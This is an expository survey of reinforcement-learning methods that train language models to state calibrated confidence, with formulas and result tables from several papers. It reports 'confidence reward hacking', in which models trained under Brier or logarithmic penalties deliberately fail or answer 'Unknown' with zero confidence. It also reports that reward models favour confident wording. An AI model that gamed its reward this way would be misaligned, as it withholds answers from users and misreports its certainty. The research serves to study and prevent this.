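A model that has a 70% chance of being right and honestly states 70% confidence still loses 0.21 on average under the Brier penalty, while a model that writes gibberish and states a confidence of 0 loses nothing. The logarithmic penalty creates the same incentive, so under either rule the best policy is to fail on every question that the model isn't certain to get right.

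A model trained on the Brier penalty alone can learn to fail on purpose. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) further trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way, starting from one that answered 63% of questions correctly. It ended up giving empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, which made it perfectly calibrated but reduced its accuracy to zero.

To avoid teaching the model to fail on purpose, the developer can either keep the training from changing the model's answers or add a reward for correct answers.

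### Training only the confidence

In *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), the model answers a question and then writes its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. The training treats the answer as fixed text and applies the reward only to the confidence. It never reinforces the choice of answer, so it doesn't teach the model to fail on purpose.

The reward is logarithmic, with a cap on the penalty. Without the cap, a wrong answer given with a confidence of 10 would receive an infinite penalty, so the program treats 10 as a probability of 0.999 and 0 as 0.001. This limits the penalty to 6.9, before a final rescaling of all rewards. Even with the cap, giving a confidence of 10 instead of 9 raises the expected reward only if the answer is at least 97.8% likely to be right. Under the Brier penalty, the threshold would be 95%.

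The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

| Questions | Calibration error, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|
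| TriviaQA | 0.346 → 0.023 | 0.59 → 0.86 |
| QAMPARI (several answers each) | 0.532 → 0.082 | 0.60 → 0.69 |
| MedQA, not used in training | 0.448 → 0.115 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
| CommonsenseQA, not used in training | 0.282 → 0.293 | 0.54 → 0.64 |

Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 63%. A probe was slightly better calibrated there, with an error of 0.019, but its calibration error was 0.210 on the medical questions and 0.482 on CommonsenseQA. The trained confidence therefore generalised better to those two datasets, although on CommonsenseQA it was no closer to the true accuracy than before training.

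Results varied by model. The calibration error of Qwen-2.5-3B fell from 0.533 to 0.148, which is still high, while that of Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.026. Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested no models with more than 9 billion parameters.

### Adding a reward for correct answers

Separating the confidence from the answer means that this stage of training can't improve accuracy. Damani and colleagues train both together with RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The reward is correctness minus the Brier penalty:

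R = a − (c − a)²

A correct answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 90% earns −0.81. If the model states its true chance of being right, its average reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p²

A model that answers with probability p of being right, and reports p as its confidence, earns p² on average. This is never less than the 0 it would earn by giving up with confidence 0. Since p² rises with p, the reward favours the model's best answer and an honest confidence.

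In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the right confidence would vary. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence. They then tested it on HotpotQA questions with all the evidence present and on six other question sets:

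| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR lowered accuracy by about one point, which is within the margin of error, and nearly eliminated calibration error. It also did slightly better than a second 7-billion-parameter model trained only to predict whether answers were right.

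*Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, an article from MIT EECS, the department where the work was done, puts the reduction in calibration error at "up to 90 percent". That matches the result on HotpotQA. On the six other datasets, the average error fell by a little over half, to 0.21, which is still high.

The average also hides large differences between datasets. The RLCR model's calibration error was 0.06 on TriviaQA but 0.34 on SimpleQA, where it got only 12% right. Its error on CommonsenseQA was 0.30, worse than the 0.09 of the model trained only for correctness. That model gave near-certain confidence for every answer, and its error was low on CommonsenseQA because 91% of its answers there were right.

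Most of the improvement in calibration comes from the reward rather than the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to write a similar analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Another approach is to train only the confidence, by applying the Brier penalty just to the analysis and confidence of a model already trained for correctness. This reached a calibration error of 0.08 on HotpotQA and 0.25 elsewhere, with 62.0% accuracy on HotpotQA, so it is a reasonable choice for someone who already has a well-trained model. A fixed reward of 0.5 for abstaining gave much worse confidence estimates (a calibration error of 0.31 on HotpotQA), probably because it only teaches the model whether its chance of success is above or below one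 half.

On mathematics problems, RLCR lowered calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy at about 73%. A variant that was first trained to imitate written analyses from DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest calibration error, at 0.08, but its accuracy on other subjects was only 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. This variant often reasoned to the correct answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

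RLCR doesn't stop a model from making things up. Damani and colleagues give the example of a question about who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The correctness-only model named Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence, and the RLCR model named David W. Schiedek with 25%. The winner was Annick Bricaud. The RLCR model's answer is less misleading, but only if the reader sees the confidence or a program filters out low-confidence answers.

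A later paper, *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026), lets the model give several answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier penalty. This suits medical diagnosis, where a patient's symptoms may fit several conditions. On one set of diagnostic cases, the model scored 0.77 for correct diagnoses, compared with 0.65 for three separate answers from an RLCR model. However, the accuracy of the top-ranked diagnosis fell from 0.55 to 0.43.

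### How large the penalty can be

RLCR subtracts the Brier penalty with a weight of exactly 1. A developer who cares more about overconfidence might double it. With a weight of λ, an honest attempt earns

p − λp(1 − p)

on average. For λ above 1 this is negative whenever p is below 1 − 1/λ. At λ = 2 it equals 2p² − p, so giving up pays on every question that the model has less than a 50% chance of getting right. At λ = 4 the break-even probability is 75%.

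The table gives the average reward for an honest attempt. Giving up with confidence 0 earns 0 in every column:

| Chance of being right | Brier penalty alone | Correctness minus Brier | Correctness minus twice Brier | Correctness minus logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
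| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With an unweighted logarithmic penalty, an attempt earns more expected reward than failing on purpose only if its chance of success is above 65%. Reducing the penalty's weight helps, but no positive weight removes the problem completely, because the penalty for a correct answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 0.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this behaviour confidence reward hacking: answering wrongly on purpose, with low confidence, because it earns more than an honest attempt. They worked out exactly which rewards are free of it. Let f(c) be the reward for a correct answer with stated confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. In a slightly rearranged form, their theorem says that a reward never favours dishonest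 confidence or deliberate failure if and only if there is a function u(c), nowhere negative, such that

f′(c) = (1 − c)u(c)

g′(c) = −c·u(c)

f(0) ≥ g(0)

Here f′ and g′ are the rates at which the rewards change as confidence rises, and f(0) and g(0) are the values the rewards approach as confidence falls to 0.

The equations for f′ and g′ ensure that the model can't increase its average reward by misstating its confidence. As the model raises its stated confidence c, its average reward changes at the rate p·f′(c) + (1 − p)·g′(c), which simplifies to (p − c)u(c). This rate is positive or zero when c is below p and negative or zero when c is above p, so no other stated confidence gives a higher average reward than c = p.

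The condition f(0) ≥ g(0) prevents deliberate failure. For an honest model, the average reward rises with p at the rate f(p) − g(p), so better answers never earn less as long as a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one with the same confidence. Since f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases, this holds at every confidence level if it holds at 0.

Developers can easily test a reward by checking that, at confidence 0, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. With a Brier penalty of weight λ, the correct answer earns 1 − λ and the wrong one earns 0, so λ must not exceed 1. A logarithmic penalty fails the test because the correct answer earns minus infinity. Damani and colleagues proved a similar result for rewards that add a fixed bonus for correctness, and Tan and colleagues later extended it to bonuses that depend on confidence.

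A reward for correctness alone also passes, with u(c) = 0 everywhere. It doesn't encourage deliberate failure, but it doesn't correct overconfidence either, because the reward is the same whatever confidence the model states. If u(c) is above 0 everywhere, the true probability is the single best confidence to state.

### Where models give up in practice

Damani and colleagues confirmed in an artificial task that the logarithmic penalty can teach a model to fail on purpose. The model saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also reply "−1" with confidence 0. When the reward was correctness minus the logarithmic penalty, the model replied "−1" almost every time and got nothing right. With the Brier penalty, it predicted 34.4% of draws correctly and had a calibration error of 0.02.

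No such collapse appeared on HotpotQA, however, where the logarithmic version got 59.5% right, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version. But the test used only questions with all the evidence present, so it could have missed a model that gives up mainly on questions with missing evidence.

Tan and colleagues looked for exactly that. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different rewards and measured accuracy by difficulty. HotpotQA-Modified is their own version with two sources removed at random, and BigMath and DeepMath are sets of mathematics problems:

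| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, medium | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 32.3% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
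| Correctness minus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 31.2% |

The doubled Brier penalty reduced the number of correct answers by about a sixth on easy HotpotQA-Modified questions and by more than half on hard ones. The formula predicts this, since hard questions are the ones where the chance of success is below 50%. Some of the trained models replied "Unknown" with confidence 0.

When the evidence for a question is missing, a user may want the model to reply "Unknown", and Tan and colleagues leave open whether that reply should count as correct. But the drop on medium questions, from 42.5% to 23.2%, shows that the model also stopped answering many questions it could have got right.

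The formula doesn't predict how far the behaviour will spread. On DeepMath, the doubled penalty led to complete collapse, even on easy problems. On hard BigMath problems it did almost no damage, although the model solved only about a third of them. This may be partly because the model solves most of that third reliably and has almost no chance on the other two thirds, so it loses nothing by giving up on those. Tan and colleagues leave the question of when hacking occurs to future work. So a developer who sees no loss of accuracy on one set of questions can't assume that a heavy penalty is safe on another.

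Seven of the rewards they tested meet the theorem's conditions with u(c) above 0. Six of these kept accuracy within four points of the correctness-only reward on every set and difficulty level. The seventh, a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic penalties, cut accuracy on easy DeepMath problems to 33.1%.

A lighter logarithmic penalty, with a weight of about 0.19, also did well, and the model kept its full accuracy. At this weight, the incentive to fail on purpose exists only at confidences below about 0.5%. Setting that level as the minimum stated confidence would remove the incentive.

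### Leaning towards over- or underconfidence

The theorem lets developers choose the function u(c), which determines which errors in confidence receive larger penalties. The Brier penalty has a constant u(c), so it penalises overstating the confidence by 0.2 as much as understating it by 0.2. If u(c) falls as c rises, errors at high confidence are penalised less, so overstatement receives a smaller penalty than understatement, and the reverse holds if u(c) rises with c.

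Tan and colleagues arranged several rewards along this range. The hybrid is close to the underconfident end. It gives c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. For a model with a 70% chance of being right, these are the average losses compared with stating 0.7:

| Reward | Loss from stating 0.9 | Loss from stating 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "Overconfidence-4" | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 0.040 | 0.040 |
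| Brier-logarithmic hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

The hybrid penalises overstating confidence almost three times as much as understating it. "Overconfidence-4" belongs to a family of rewards in which a number sets how far each one leans towards overconfidence. As that number grows, the reward approaches the plain correctness reward, which is why Tan and colleagues place correctness-only training at the overconfident end.

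The trained models' overconfidence followed the expected order. On BigMath, the model trained with the correctness-only reward was the most overconfident, followed by the one trained with a strongly overconfident-leaning reward, while the models trained with the Brier and hybrid rewards were well calibrated. The trend was similar for the other question sets and for Gemma 4 E2B, except for Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many answers were in an invalid format.

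Each of these rewards has its highest expected value when the model states the true probability, so a leaning towards overconfidence or underconfidence matters only because, in practice, models can't estimate that probability exactly. A reward that leans towards underconfidence can produce a well-calibrated model if training would otherwise leave it overconfident.

The hybrid's loss of accuracy on DeepMath suggests that strongly favouring caution can hurt performance even without an incentive to fail. This may be because the hybrid gives very little reward for trying hard problems. At a 10% chance of success, an honest attempt receives an average reward of about 0.005, compared with 0.01 under correctness minus Brier and 0.1 under correctness alone. The difference in reward between trying and giving up may be too small for training to pick up reliably.

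Tan and colleagues warn that grading errors also shift the model's stated confidence. The model learns to state the chance that the grader will accept its answer. If the grader rejects one correct answer in five and accepts no wrong ones, a model that is certain of its answer gets the most reward by stating 80%.

### From abstention thresholds to a confidence score

These rewards are closely related to the penalty of t/(1 − t) that makes answering worthwhile only above a threshold t. A single threshold teaches the model only which side of t it is on. But suppose that the model states a confidence c, and a program releases the answer to every user whose threshold is below c and abstains for the rest. The reward can then be the average payoff over all users, where w(t) is the weight given to threshold t:

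- Correct answer: ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt
- Wrong answer: −∫₀ᶜ w(t)·t/(1 − t) dt

Stating the true probability is the best choice because it leads to the right decision for every user. If the stated confidence is too high, the program also releases the answer to users for whom it isn't reliable enough, and if the confidence is too low, the program withholds the answer from users who would have benefited.

Tan and colleagues prove that any such average meets the conditions of their theorem. With the weight 2(1 − t), the integrals come to 1 − (1 − c)² and −c², which is the RLCR reward. With equal weights, they give the hybrid. The hybrid is much harsher on overconfidence because it counts the penalty of 99 for a wrong answer at a 99% threshold in full, while RLCR scales it down to about 2.

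Wu, Liu and colleagues (*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) tested this idea on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They first tried the direct approach of choosing a random threshold for each training question and stating it in the prompt. The model refused about equally often whatever the threshold, and too often even at a threshold of 0, where it should always answer. Similar attempts by Terven and colleagues and by Moon failed in much the same way.

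Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to noise in the training signal. The size of the penalties probably contributes too. When thresholds are drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the average penalty for a wrong answer is infinite, so a few questions with very high thresholds can outweigh the rest.

They then had the model state a confidence and averaged the reward over thresholds t. They rescaled the payoffs to 1 for a correct answer, 2t − 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which keeps the same threshold without the huge penalties. Averaging these payoffs evenly over t gives the RLCR reward again.

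A second version gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, where users want either every guess or almost no errors, which produces a logarithmic reward. Wu and colleagues cap the confidence at both ends and set the constants so that correct and wrong answers both earn 0 at the lowest confidence. The reward therefore passes the test against deliberate failure.

They also tried using PPO's critic, the network that estimates the expected reward during training. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this estimate is also an estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. The critic was a strong alternative, but it requires keeping a second network when the model is in use.

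The main measure was how much the ratio of correct to wrong answers improved when the program withheld low-confidence answers. This improvement was expressed as a logarithm and averaged over thresholds. After training on mathematics, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.806 on BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems, while GPT-5 scored 0.207. If the logarithm is natural, the ratio improved by a factor of about 2.2 for the small model and 1.2 for GPT-5.

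This result supports the claim that a small model can learn to sort its own good answers from its bad ones. It doesn't mean that the small model gave more reliable answers than GPT-5. The measure compares each model with its own results when it answers everything, and a model that makes more mistakes has more to gain from withholding them. The small model had also trained on mathematics with this goal.

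The skill partly carried over to SimpleQA's factual questions, where the model's calibration error was similar to that of Grok-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly.

Wu and colleagues also extended the method to individual steps in a written solution. Removing an uncertain step would often make the rest unintelligible, so the program highlights it instead. The steps had no labels, so the model had to learn its confidence in each one from whether the final answer was right. On the same kind of logarithmic measure, highlighting scored 0.183, far less than withholding whole answers did but more than Gemini-2.5-Pro's 0.019.

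## How reliably can a model's confidence be measured?

All the rewards described above score a probability that the model writes next to its answer. A developer can also measure confidence from the model's choice of words, the probabilities it assigns to those words, and how often it gives the same answer when asked again. These measures often disagree, so the effect of an overconfidence penalty depends on which one the developer uses.

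### Four measures of the same answer

Suppose a user asks when the Suez Canal opened, and the model replies: "I think it was 1869. Confidence: 90%." With invented figures, the measures might look like this:

| Measure | Result | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 90% | A number the reader can see, for any kind of answer | Differences between answers, if the model writes 90% after most of them |
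| Hedging words | "I think" | How sure the answer sounds | The exact level, because readers interpret the words differently |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.98 | How strongly the model prefers "1869" at that point in the text | Doubts about the reasoning that led there |
| Agreement across samples | 6 of 10 answers are 1869 | How much the answer varies between attempts | Mistakes that the model repeats every time |

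Hedging words are the hardest to turn into a number. *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (2025) uses lists of 65 certainty expressions and 70 hedging expressions. "Could" is on the hedging list, so "steamships could use the canal" would count as a hedge. Human raters also disagree with each other. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five people rated the confidence of "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021" from 45 to 65 out of 100. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) allows for this by giving each phrase a spread of confidence levels instead of one number.

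Hedging can also be a matter of style. One prompt in *MetaFaith* (2025) encourages it by telling the model it has a "shy and bashful" personality. A penalty based on wording could teach a model that tone without making it better at recognising its mistakes.

A common way to measure a model's confidence in an answer of several tokens is to multiply the tokens' probabilities. This makes an answer look uncertain if it is long or can be worded in several ways. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, avoid this by asking the model whether its answer is correct and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the confidence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75.

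Measuring confidence by agreement among sampled answers requires generating many answers, and it scores a firmly held false belief as highly as knowledge. Li, He and colleagues, in *From Sampling to Cognition*, found such cases when they sampled ten answers from Llama-3-8B for each TriviaQA question. With an answer key, a developer can instead count the share of correct samples, but that share is 0 whether the model repeats one wrong answer or gives ten different ones. Li and colleagues therefore train the model to state a confidence of 0.25 when it repeats one wrong answer and 0 when its wrong answers all differ. These targets may describe the model's beliefs better, but they train it to state more confidence in an answer that is always wrong.

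### Calibration error and AUROC

To compute expected calibration error (ECE), a program sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten. It then averages the gaps between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. AUROC compares the confidence of right answers with that of wrong ones, and a tie counts as half.

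Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right:

| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Model B | 90% | 60% | 0.25 | 1 | 0.115 |

Model A has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Model B's confidence is further from its accuracy, but a program that released only answers above 75% confidence would release all of Model B's right answers and none of its wrong ones. The Brier penalty reflects both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, and it is lower for Model B.

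Calibration error can also fall when a model's confidence hasn't changed. A model that always states 95% confidence has an error of 0.35 at 60% accuracy and 0.15 at 80%. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) also report an overconfidence measure, a version of calibration error that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This measure would also fall in the example above, so an increase despite better accuracy is strong evidence of growing overconfidence. They found such an increase when they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO for correctness alone. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the overconfidence measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

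Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, compared several measures on the same answers. They trained Qwen3-8B for correctness on mathematics and tested it on mathematics and on six other sets of reasoning and factual questions. The last row uses a separate estimator trained to predict whether the model's answers are right:

| Measure | Calibration error, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | Calibration error, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
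|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Token probability | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Separate estimator | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.57 |

On mathematics, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence did. On the other sets, neither did much better than chance. The separate estimator halved the calibration error on those sets but was hardly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so calibration error alone would make it look much more useful than it was.

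### Separating confidence from reasoning

RLCR subtracts a Brier penalty from the correctness reward and gives the whole response a single score. Ma and colleagues argue that its two goals, accuracy and calibration, can conflict. In their proof, they assume that right answers tend to carry higher confidence. Making right answers more likely then raises the average confidence, which an overconfident model needs to lower. But they treat accuracy as fixed, and in practice better accuracy also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy, so the conflict may be milder than the theorem implies.

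DCPO rewards the reasoning only for correctness and the stated confidence only for being close to a target. The target combines whether the answer was correct with the share of correct answers in its group, which depends less on luck than a single outcome does. On five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO lowered Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128. It matched GRPO's accuracy and beat RLCR's by 4.3 points.

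Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, trained the same model with both methods and confirmed only DCPO's accuracy advantage. On a partly different set of mathematics tests, DCPO got 72.2% right and RLCR 68.2%, but DCPO's calibration error was higher, at 0.217 compared with 0.159.

DCPO's formula may contribute to this, because it penalises the absolute distance from the target instead of the squared distance. Suppose a model gets a question right 70% of the time and can't tell which attempts are right. If the two parts of the target count equally and the group is large, the target is 0.85 after a right answer and 0.35 after a wrong one. The model minimises the average distance by always stating 0.85, which is overconfident.

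Lee and Lee keep RLCR's combined reward but ask the model for a second number, r, its confidence that its reasoning is correct. With c as the confidence in the answer, RL-ARC makes a further deduction:

- λ₁(c − r)² if the answer is right
- λ₂r² if the answer is wrong

When both weights are 1, a right answer with c = 0.9 and r = 0.5 loses an extra 0.16, and a wrong answer with r = 0.8 loses an extra 0.64.

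The table compares RL-ARC with RLCR on Qwen3-8B after training on mathematics:

| Questions and training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| Mathematics, RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| Other sets, RLCR | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Other sets, RL-ARC | 51.6% | 0.17 | 0.69 |

The reward checks only the final answer, not the reasoning, so some of the improvement may come from generally lower confidence. With both weights at 1, a model with a 70% chance of being right earns the most on average by stating a confidence of about 0.58 in its answer and 0.40 in its reasoning. Lower numbers reduce calibration error when a model is overconfident, as these models are on unfamiliar questions. But simply lowering every number wouldn't improve AUROC, so the AUROC gain on mathematics suggests that stating confidence in the reasoning does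 help. On Qwen2.5-7B, AUROC outside mathematics was 0.54 for both methods.

### The same few numbers for right and wrong answers

Fan and colleagues found that models' stated confidences cluster on a few values, and that right and wrong answers share those values. Models trained with GRPO, RLCR and DCPO effectively used fewer than ten levels, and the clustering was already visible before training. On programming tasks, the DCPO model gave its highest value to half of all answers, so a developer who wanted to release only the best quarter couldn't select them with any confidence threshold.

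Token probabilities contain some of the information that is lost when a model writes its confidence as a single number. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of writing 0.9 and a 40% chance of writing 0.7. The weighted average, 0.82, is more informative than either number. Using such averages raised the GRPO model's AUROC on mathematics from 0.78 to 0.86 without retraining, but its calibration error stayed at about 0.19.

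Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO, replaces the written number with a "readout". The model writes its answer and an analysis of what might be wrong with it. A program then reads the probabilities of two special tokens, one for high confidence and one for low:

c = P(high) / (P(high) + P(low))

The readout is differentiable, so the training program can calculate how a small change in each parameter would change c and adjust the parameters to move c directly towards a target. When the model writes its confidence as a number, the program has only the reward for that number and must test others to see whether they would receive a higher one.

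CREDO's calibration loss is (c − t)², where c is the model's confidence in an answer and t, the target, is the average of the answer's outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and its group's accuracy. If six of the group's eight answers are right, t is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one. CREDO also gives more weight in training to answers whose outcome is far from c, such as confident mistakes.

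These are the mathematics results for Qwen3-8B, from one training run per method:

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only (GRPO) | 71.7% | 0.174 | 0.820 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.167 | 0.837 |
| DCPO | 71.5% | 0.222 | 0.846 |
| GRPO with a separate confidence output | 70.2% | 0.106 | 0.902 |
| CREDO's readout, trained only through rewards | 69.5% | 0.262 | 0.869 |
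| CREDO with the digits of a written number instead of the two tokens | 67.6% | 0.251 | 0.671 |
| CREDO | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.933 |

Removing either the two tokens or the direct training raised the calibration error above 0.25. Replacing the tokens with digits also caused the largest drop in accuracy and AUROC. The separate output, which is trained directly but plays no part in training the answers, achieved most of CREDO's improvement in calibration. The gap was wider on programming tasks, where its calibration error was 0.125 compared with CREDO's 0.052. CREDO also had 372 usable thresholds on mathematics, while the three other trained models had between 15 and 22.

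Fan and colleagues show that CREDO's target introduces some bias. If an attempt has a 90% chance of being right on a question the model usually gets right half the time, the best readout under this target is about 0.73. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, and the experiments cover models of up to 8 billion parameters.

### Why ordinary token probabilities stay near 1

CREDO trains its two tokens specifically to express confidence. The probability of an ordinary answer token is much less informative when the model reasons first. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from three Qwen3 models. In 95% to nearly 100% of the responses, the token for the final choice had a probability above 0.99, whether or not the choice was right.

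Their explanation is that the reasoning has already settled the choice before the model writes its answer, so the final token only states that conclusion. To test this, they replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that supported a different choice. The model switched to that choice in 92% to 100% of cases, again giving it a probability close to 1.

This would explain why rewarding correctness can't fix the probabilities. Reinforcement learning strengthens some of the responses the model already produces, and few of them show a moderate probability. On CommonsenseQA, GRPO lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's calibration error from 0.210 to 0.170, largely because accuracy rose. Supervised training on the correct choices lowered it to 0.088. But the supervised model answered without reasoning, so it had no written conclusion to copy, and the comparison doesn't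 isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

Yaldiz and colleagues address this by training the final token separately. When the answer is right, training pushes its probability towards 1, and when it is wrong, training pushes all the options towards equal probability. This reduced the error to 0.129, but accuracy was 79.2%, compared with 81.8% for GRPO. The targets still favour overconfidence. With two options, a model that is right 70% of the time moves towards giving its answer a probability of 0.85 (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5).

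Xie and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning degrades token-probability confidence because it keeps raising the probability of anything that earns slightly more reward. Supervised training instead matches the probabilities to the frequencies in the data. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, three kinds of further training on the same seven tasks:

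| Further training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |

Supervised training clearly improved the probabilities, at least on the tasks it used as training examples. The evidence that reinforcement learning had damaged them is weaker. Xie and colleagues had no version of the model from before its original reinforcement learning, and another round of GRPO made neither measure worse. Ma and colleagues' before-and-after comparison supports the claim more directly, but it covers only one model.

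With this improvement, a developer could use the model's confidence to control how often it searched for information. Xie and colleagues had the model search only when its confidence was below a threshold. Before supervised training, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a search only from 25% to 31%, because most confidences were close to 0 or 1. After training, the same change raised it from 2% to 84%.

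### Reward models prefer confident wording

A learned reward model usually scores answers to open-ended requests that have no answer key. If it favours confident wording, it rewards the overconfidence that a penalty is meant to discourage. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this by adding confidence scores from 0 to 10 to pairs of answers that people had already ranked.

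The reward model ArmoRM originally scored the better answer higher in 2,737 pairs and the worse one higher in 231. When the worse answer came with high confidence and the better one with low confidence, ArmoRM scored the worse answer higher in 1,754 pairs and the better one higher in 1,198. It also scored two copies of each worse answer that differed only in the confidence line. The high-confidence copy scored higher 2,598 times and the low-confidence copy 374 times.

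Leng and colleagues propose two corrections. PPO-M retrains the reward model on copies of each answer, so that it prefers high confidence on the better answers and low confidence on the worse ones. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence line, gets a score q for the answer, and compares q with a running average m of recent scores:

reward = q + 2(q − m)(s − 0.5)

Here s is the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 1 point above average gains 0.8 if s is 0.9 and loses 0.8 if s is 0.1.

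Neither correction needs an answer key, so both teach the model to match the reward model's preferences, which may differ from the truth. PPO-C also gives the model no incentive to state a moderate confidence. Its adjustment is linear in the stated confidence s, so the model does best by stating 1 for an answer likely to score above average and 0 for one likely to score below.

The results on Llama-3-8B are better than this suggests. On school mathematics problems with written reasoning, calibration error fell from 0.257 with plain PPO to 0.191 with PPO-M and 0.155 with PPO-C. But AUROC rose only from 0.52 with plain PPO to 0.55 with PPO-M and 0.56 with PPO-C. On one set of science questions, Mistral-7B trained with PPO-M had a calibration error of just 0.011 but an AUROC of 0.51, which is close to Model A in the example above.

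Li and colleagues later retested PPO-M on general-knowledge and common-sense questions. For Llama-3-8B, its calibration error was 0.268, lower than plain PPO's 0.309 but no better than the untrained model's 0.265. For Mistral-7B, its error was 0.187, slightly higher than plain PPO's 0.182. Rewarding Doubt, which scores the stated confidence against actual correctness, had lower errors on both models, 0.098 for Llama-3-8B and 0.153 for Mistral-7B. An answer key, when one exists, seems a better basis for the reward than a corrected reward model.

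Newer reward models still favor confident wording. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the top model in a public ranking. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Adding this hedge to the right answer also made them less accurate at picking it over a wrong one, by an average of 22.6%.

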